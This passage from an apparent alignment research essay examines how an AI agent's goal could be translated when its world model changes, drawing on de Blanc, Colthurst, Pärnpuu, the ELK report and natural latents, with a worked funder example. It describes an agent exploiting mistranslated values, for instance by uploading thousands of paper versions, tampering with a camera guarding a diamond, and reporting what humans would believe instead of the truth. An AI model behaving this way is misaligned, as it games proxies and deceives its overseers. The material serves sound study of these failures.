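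Yang and colleagues didn't compare SAE-IDF with specialised matchers such as LogMap, and ranking candidates doesn't test whether an entity has a counterpart. More importantly for goals, the same network processes both written vocabularies, so the method matches them through one world model. To match two world models, someone would first have to match their dictionaries, where the 30% figure and the splitting problem would apply again.

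### Agents with explicit records

Some AI systems store part of their knowledge outside the network, in a knowledge graph or database. Many also act through tools, whose interfaces list named functions, fields and data types. Symbolic matching applies directly to these parts, since all the inputs in the first column of the earlier table may be available, except perhaps axioms.

Suppose the funder's agent pays through a tool with a field called "accepted", and a new version of the tool replaces it with "decision" and "conditions_met". A schema matcher can compare the names and types, and engineers can run both versions on last year's papers to see which combination of the new fields gives the same payments. They can also use the old field's documentation, which a direction in a network doesn't have.

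Schema matching covers only the written part of the goal. If a network fills in the fields from decision letters, replacing that network could change what the agent counts as an acceptance without changing any field names, so there would be nothing for the schema matcher to translate.

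## Carrying a goal across an alignment

Even a good alignment between an agent's old world model and its new one doesn't give every new state a value. De Blanc's paper on ontological crises contains a formula for calculating those values.

### Averaging over old states

The formula uses a map from new states to old ones. A new state may not match any single old state, so de Blanc makes the map probabilistic. If φ(o | n) is the probability that new state n corresponds to old state o, the carried utility of n is

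U′(n) = Σ φ(o | n) · U(o)

The sum runs over all old states, so a new state is worth the average of the old utilities it might correspond to, weighted by probability. For the funder, a conditional acceptance counts as an AcceptedPaper with probability 0.4, so it is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. A year with 10 final and 5 conditional acceptances is worth 12, the same as the expected payment in the earlier example. The formula can assign a value to every state only because somebody supplied probabilities such as the 0.4 used here.

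De Blanc derives the probabilities from the structure of the two models, which he assumes have the same actions and possible observations. If the maps between the models are good, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models should predict similar observations for corresponding states. A program searches for the pair of maps, one in each direction, with the smallest total mismatch.

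He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The old model has four positions and the new one has five. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column adds a different goal, which values the old positions at 1 to 4 from left to right.

| New position | Corresponding old position | Value, "right end" | Value, "further right is better" |
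|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The shared actions and observations do the work of seed correspondences here. Without them, a map that reversed the corridor would fit equally well.

De Blanc says that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. His figures support this for the two end positions, but the middle of the five positions maps back to itself only 28% of the time. He calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large ontologies.

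### A staircase

Thomas Colthurst argued in 2013 that the carried utility probably isn't the one the agent wants. In his example, the old world is a line of positions from 0 to 9, and each position's utility is its number, so the agent wants to reach the high end. Then the agent discovers there are 100 positions, from 0 to 99. New position x corresponds to old position x/10, rounded down.

The carried utility is then 0 for the first ten positions, 1 for the next ten, and so on. An agent moving up from 30 gains nothing until it reaches 40, where it gains 1. If each step has a small penalty, the agent will stop at 90, nine positions short of the end.

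Colthurst would prefer a smooth utility such as x/10. He also wants the average over each block of ten to equal the old utility, but x/10 averages 3.45 over positions 30 to 39 instead of 3. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere fixes this. The offset doesn't change which positions the agent prefers, but it could matter if the agent can leave the line for an outcome worth 0. Positions 0 to 4 now have negative values, so an agent there would leave.

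A probabilistic map doesn't have to produce jumps. For example, position 38 could correspond to old position 3 with probability 0.55 and to 4 with probability 0.45. If the probabilities shift gradually along the whole line, the carried utility at position x can be x/11, which rises steadily from 0 to 9. De Blanc's corridor map is similar in that it matches ends with ends and blends the positions between them.

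| Position | Staircase | x/10 − 0.45 | x/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 39 | 3 | 3.45 | 3.55 |
| 40 | 4 | 3.55 | 3.64 |
| 90 | 9 | 8.55 | 8.18 |
| 99 | 9 | 9.45 | 9.00 |

The reply is right about the jumps, but it doesn't give Colthurst everything he asked for. Under x/11 the last ten positions average 8.59 instead of 9. No probabilistic map can produce x/10 − 0.45, because an average of numbers between 0 and 9 can't be −0.45 or 9.45.

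The staircase and the straight lines also lead to different choices. Suppose the agent can go to position 89 for certain, or toss a coin and end up at 80 or 90. On the staircase, the coin toss is worth 8.5 on average and the certain option is worth 8, so the agent gambles. With either straight line, the agent takes the certain option.

### Preferences that the alignment doesn't contain

Colthurst's alignment relates each block of ten new positions to one old position. The staircase utility fits this alignment, and so does a utility that assigns position 35 a higher value than the rest of its block. The old goal gives no basis for choosing between them because the old model couldn't represent positions within a block.

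To choose, the agent needs preferences about what its utility function should be like, which Colthurst calls meta-preferences. He suggests picking the utility that best satisfies them from those with the right block averages. One possible meta-preference is smoothness, meaning that two states should have similar values if an action can easily turn one into the other. Another is symmetry, meaning that swapping two things should not change the utility if it doesn't change how the agent's actions work. He also suggests simplicity, which favours utilities that a short, fast program can compute.

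Smoothness and simplicity seem sensible for positions on a line, but they are doubtful guides for the funder. Authors can turn a conditional acceptance into a final one by making the required changes, so smoothness would give the two similar values. A funder who pays only for finished papers wants those values to differ sharply. Simplicity would probably favour "any acceptance" over "a final acceptance" because it is the shorter condition, regardless of what the funder meant.

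Colthurst accepts that mathematics won't settle this, and he makes the designer responsible for supplying good meta-preferences along with a good initial utility. In his example, a robot that is cautious about gambling with one resource later discovers another, and nothing in its old utility makes it cautious about the new one.

De Blanc ends his paper with a related idea, in which the programmer assigns utilities to some states of a single model and the agent generalises to the rest. That would need meta-preferences too, since many utility functions match the assigned values on those states but differ on the rest.

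### Acting under several candidate maps

An agent may also have several candidate maps and not know which is right. It can again take an average, weighting each map's carried utility by the probability that the map is right. More cautiously, it can count only the value a plan has under every map, much as certain answers include only those that hold in every permitted database.

Suppose the funder's agent can spend a grant either on mentoring, which would lead to 6 more final acceptances, or on a campaign that would bring in 20 more conditional ones. The probability that conditional acceptances count is again 0.4.

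| Plan | Value if they count | Value if they don't | Average | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Campaign | 20 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

An averaging agent runs the campaign, while a cautious one pays for mentoring. Mentoring yields 2 fewer papers than the campaign on average here. It yields 14 fewer if conditional acceptances count and 6 more if they don't. The averaging agent would switch to mentoring only if the probability that they count fell below 0.3, so it needs a reasonably well-calibrated estimate of that probability.

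A cautious agent needs no probabilities, but its choice depends heavily on which maps are on the list. Suppose the list also includes the swapped reading from the structural example, in which AcceptedPaper means a rejected paper. Neither plan produces any rejections, so both now have a guaranteed value of 0, and the cautious agent has no reason to do anything. This happens even if the swapped reading has a one-in-a-million probability. The agent could drop very unlikely maps, but then it would need calibrated probabilities.

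Averaging errs in the opposite direction when an unlikely map assigns enormous values. Suppose there is a 1% chance that every uploaded version of an accepted paper counts separately. Uploading 10,000 versions of one paper is then worth at least 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 papers on average, far more than the campaign. The cautious agent values this plan at one paper at most.

In his University of Tartu master's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), Rao Pärnpuu describes a more extreme case, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent whose goal refers to atoms learns that the world consists of smaller particles. It might decide that these particles are an illusion and act for the sake of other possible worlds where atoms are fundamental.

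Asking the funder is often better than either rule. With a reliable answer, the agent would run the campaign if conditional acceptances count and choose mentoring if they don't, for an average of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 6 = 11.6 papers. Even if the answer is wrong 20% of the time, the average is about 9.8, still more than the 8 the agent gets without asking.

### Searching for the best option

An agent also uses an alignment differently than a database user does. The user runs whatever queries come up, while the agent searches for the option with the highest value under its translated goal. This search can turn a small error rate into a large one.

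Suppose an agent has 100 options and the translation is wrong about 5 of them. This 95% accuracy is close to the precision of the best matcher on the Anatomy track. If the carried values of the 5 wrong options are distributed like the rest, the top option is one of the 5 only 5% of the time. But if the errors give worthless options the highest values, the top option is always one of the 5.

Errors can do nearly as much damage without being so extreme. Suppose the values of the 95 correctly mapped options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of the 5 wrong ones between 0 and 2. Half of the wrong values then look perfectly ordinary. The risk depends on how many options the agent compares:

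| Options compared | Chance that the best one is wrongly mapped |
|---|---|
| 1, picked at random | 5% |
| 10, picked at random | about 25% |
| All 100 | about 97% |

A more thorough search makes the outcome worse. If the search covers all 100 options, there is a 31/32 chance that at least one wrong value exceeds 1, and the option with that value then beats every correctly mapped one.

Errors can also be harmless, or at worst make the agent miss something good. If the translation gives a value of 0 to the 5 options it gets wrong, the agent never picks them, so these errors don't lead it to pursue anything worthless. This is another argument for caution, since counting only guaranteed value tends to make errors underestimates.

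For an agent that searches widely and can invent new plans, the bad case is probably more likely than the even case. Real value usually takes effort, and the agent can get only a limited number of good papers accepted. A mapping error can remove that limit, as in the plan to upload 10,000 versions of a paper, and the agent then ranks such plans highest because they take little effort. An agent that chooses from a short menu written by people is closer to the even case.

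*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, makes a similar argument about an AI system that guards a diamond. The system searches over sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each, and carries out the one whose footage people would rate highest. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage can look equally good either way. This is a thought experiment, so it shows how the failure could happen but not how often it would.

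A fixed test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because its score counts errors without regard to which options the agent would choose. If researchers check all 100 options in the example, the translation scores 95% whether its errors are harmless or affect the options the agent ranks highest. The test may also omit the worst options because nobody has thought of them. If one plan in 10,000 is wrongly mapped, a random test of 200 plans has about a 98% chance of missing it, but an agent that compares all 10,000 will choose it if the translated goal gives it a high enough value. A more useful test would let the agent search first and then have people inspect the plans it ranks highest, though this only works if people can tell when those plans are worthless.

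### How hard it is to find the right map

Colthurst is fairly optimistic about finding the map itself. He thinks that almost any evidence that leads an agent to adopt a new model would also suggest how the new model relates to the old one. His example is special relativity, which limits relative velocities to the speed of light and also explains how to combine them. In that theory, two velocities u and v in the same direction combine to

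(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At everyday speeds the result is almost exactly u + v, the old rule. At half the speed of light each, they combine to 0.8c instead of c. A physicist who learns the theory therefore also learns where the old concept of velocity still works.

This is plausible when an agent revises its model by argument, as physicists do. It is less plausible when engineers train a new network from scratch, because the training data doesn't explain the old network's concepts. The examples may also be unusually easy. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, observes that writers typically choose cases where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. It also gives a case where its author doesn't know what he would want, and a better map might not help him decide.

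Pärnpuu argues that people have treated several problems of unequal difficulty as one. A bridge law, which connects a category in one model to a category in another, can solve the easiest of them. The complex correspondence for AcceptedPaper is much like a bridge law.

Translation is harder when many different things in the new model can each count as one thing in the old. Pain, for instance, may correspond to different brain states in different people, and an agent that wants to reduce pain should recognise all of them. Pärnpuu thinks further observation sometimes helps. The hardest cases are those where the old concepts have no logical connection to the new ones. Like the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, he counts the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's among these, and he concludes that the agent would need to understand both theories.

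Colthurst and Pärnpuu use the same change in physics to support opposite conclusions. Both may be partly right. The formula for velocities gives an agent a usable translation at low speeds, even if "mass" no longer means quite the same thing. Pärnpuu's ranking comes from philosophical examples, not experiments, so it works better as a checklist than as a measure of difficulty.

He also distinguishes goals that depend on a false belief. Someone who thought that witches caused disease might build an agent to eliminate witches. Once the agent learns about bacteria, no category in its new model matches "witch" well. Its designer would presumably want it to return to the original purpose of reducing disease, which a matcher can't recover from the word "witch".

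Pärnpuu reproduces Stuart Armstrong's table ranking the possible results of a failed translation by danger. Armstrong considers a roughly right but very noisy utility more dangerous than a completely scrambled one, because people would find the change harder to notice. The ranking is his judgment, but it fits the search example, where the translation was right about 95 options and still led the agent to a bad choice.

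### Two translators with the same test results

Christiano and colleagues study how to learn the translation from examples. They imagine training a "reporter", a program that answers people's questions using the AI system's internal model. People can label the right answers only in situations they understand, so the training examples all come from those situations.

Two different reporters would give the same answers on these examples. A "direct translator" works out what is true in the system's model and expresses it in human concepts. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. In the funder's case, the direct translator would report whether the conference accepted a paper, and the human simulator whether the funder's accountant would think so. Their answers differ only when the records mislead the accountant, and the accountant can't label those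 cases correctly.

One remedy is to prefer the simpler reporter, which works only if the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. The translator needs only definitions of the relevant concepts, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the definitions may become very long if the system's model is much larger and more detailed than a person's. Past some point the simulator is simpler, so this preference would select the wrong reporter. Colthurst's simplicity criterion could fail in the same way.

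Christiano and colleagues think preferring the faster reporter is somewhat better, because the direct translator can reuse conclusions the system has already reached, while the human simulator has to reason from the evidence again. But they also find possible cases where the human simulator is faster.

They reject a method if they can think of any plausible situation in which it fails, so their counterexamples don't show that the wrong reporter is the likely result. They were unsure whether matching concepts made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty. They don't expect the typical problem to be a neat change of physics, as in de Blanc's example, and worry more about messy models whose parts people wouldn't recognise as concepts.

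### Concepts that carry over to any good model

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist, whatever concepts the other model uses. A latent is something a model infers instead of observing directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Their main result has two assumptions:

- Both models make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world.
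- In each model, the latents explain everything that connects the two parts. Once an agent knows the latents, observing one part tells it nothing more about the other.

If an agent can work out a concept from either part alone, the information about that concept is part of what connects the two parts. The other model's latents explain the whole connection, so they must contain that information too. The concept is therefore a function of those latents, and a translation exists.

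Suppose the two parts are the decision letters and the printed programme, and both show which papers the conference accepted. Any new model that explains why the letters and programme agree must contain enough information to determine acceptance, even if it has no class with that name. The theorem does not guarantee this for a fact that only the letters reveal, such as whether an acceptance was conditional.

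Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it explains the whole connection between two observable parts and an agent can also work it out from either part. They prove that a latent that explains the connection is guaranteed to have a translation only if it is natural. This is because the other model might use one of the parts as its own latent, and the original latent would then have to be a function of that part alone.

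Temperature is one of their examples. In a gas that has settled to a uniform temperature, an agent can estimate the temperature from any sizeable region, and distant regions have almost nothing else in common. This supports the view that de Blanc's temperature goal would survive the change to quantum physics, at least for gases at a uniform temperature.

The guarantee still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. In one example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same result. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. But nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, so a small average error would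 be little protection if an agent could choose the coin.

Some concepts affect two observations without being recoverable from either. In an example from the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples, but neither reveals the exact temperature. If both happen below the same threshold, each reveals whether the temperature is above or below it. The post claims that whenever a looser natural latent like this exists, there is also one that either observation nearly determines. One step of its proof was invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026. The second latent could be too coarse to express a goal. If the original goal were to keep a room at 20 degrees, the translated goal would only specify whether the mirror should be foggy.

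The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The guarantee also covers only the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly, because both models have to make the same predictions. The agent's own actions could break the theorem's conditions. If it printed a false programme, the letters and the programme would no longer match on which papers the conference had accepted, and an agent could no longer work out acceptance from either one alone.

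### Recent agents that avoid the problem

In some recent research, agents revise their world models but not their goals. *RoleWorld* (2026) describes objects by their roles so that an agent can transfer knowledge between environments where objects behave differently. It achieved the highest average reward of the methods tested across seven altered environments. The agent had to transfer its knowledge of how things work, but the benchmark supplied the reward.

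In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent updates its beliefs about what causes what, while utility remains a designated variable in its model. The paper suggests it is reasonable to assume that the agent observes its own utility, whatever else it sees. The goal then needs no translation, but de Blanc's objection to reward signals applies again if the variable is only a proxy for what people want.

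*OPINE-World* (2026) is closer to goal translation because its agent doesn't know the goal in advance. The agent builds its own list of objects, properties and relations from what it observes, keeps several hypotheses about the goal, and writes a program that predicts reward. This approach suits a game in which rewards eventually show which hypothesis is right, but the funder's agent would need other evidence of what the funder meant, such as answers to questions.

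None of the three runs a matcher on an agent's goal. A small experiment of that kind seems feasible with existing tools. Researchers could write a goal in one conference ontology, translate it into another with several matchers, and have a planner search for the best state under each translation. Comparing the planner's choices with what the goal's author wanted would show whether the matchers with the highest F1 also lead to the best decisions.
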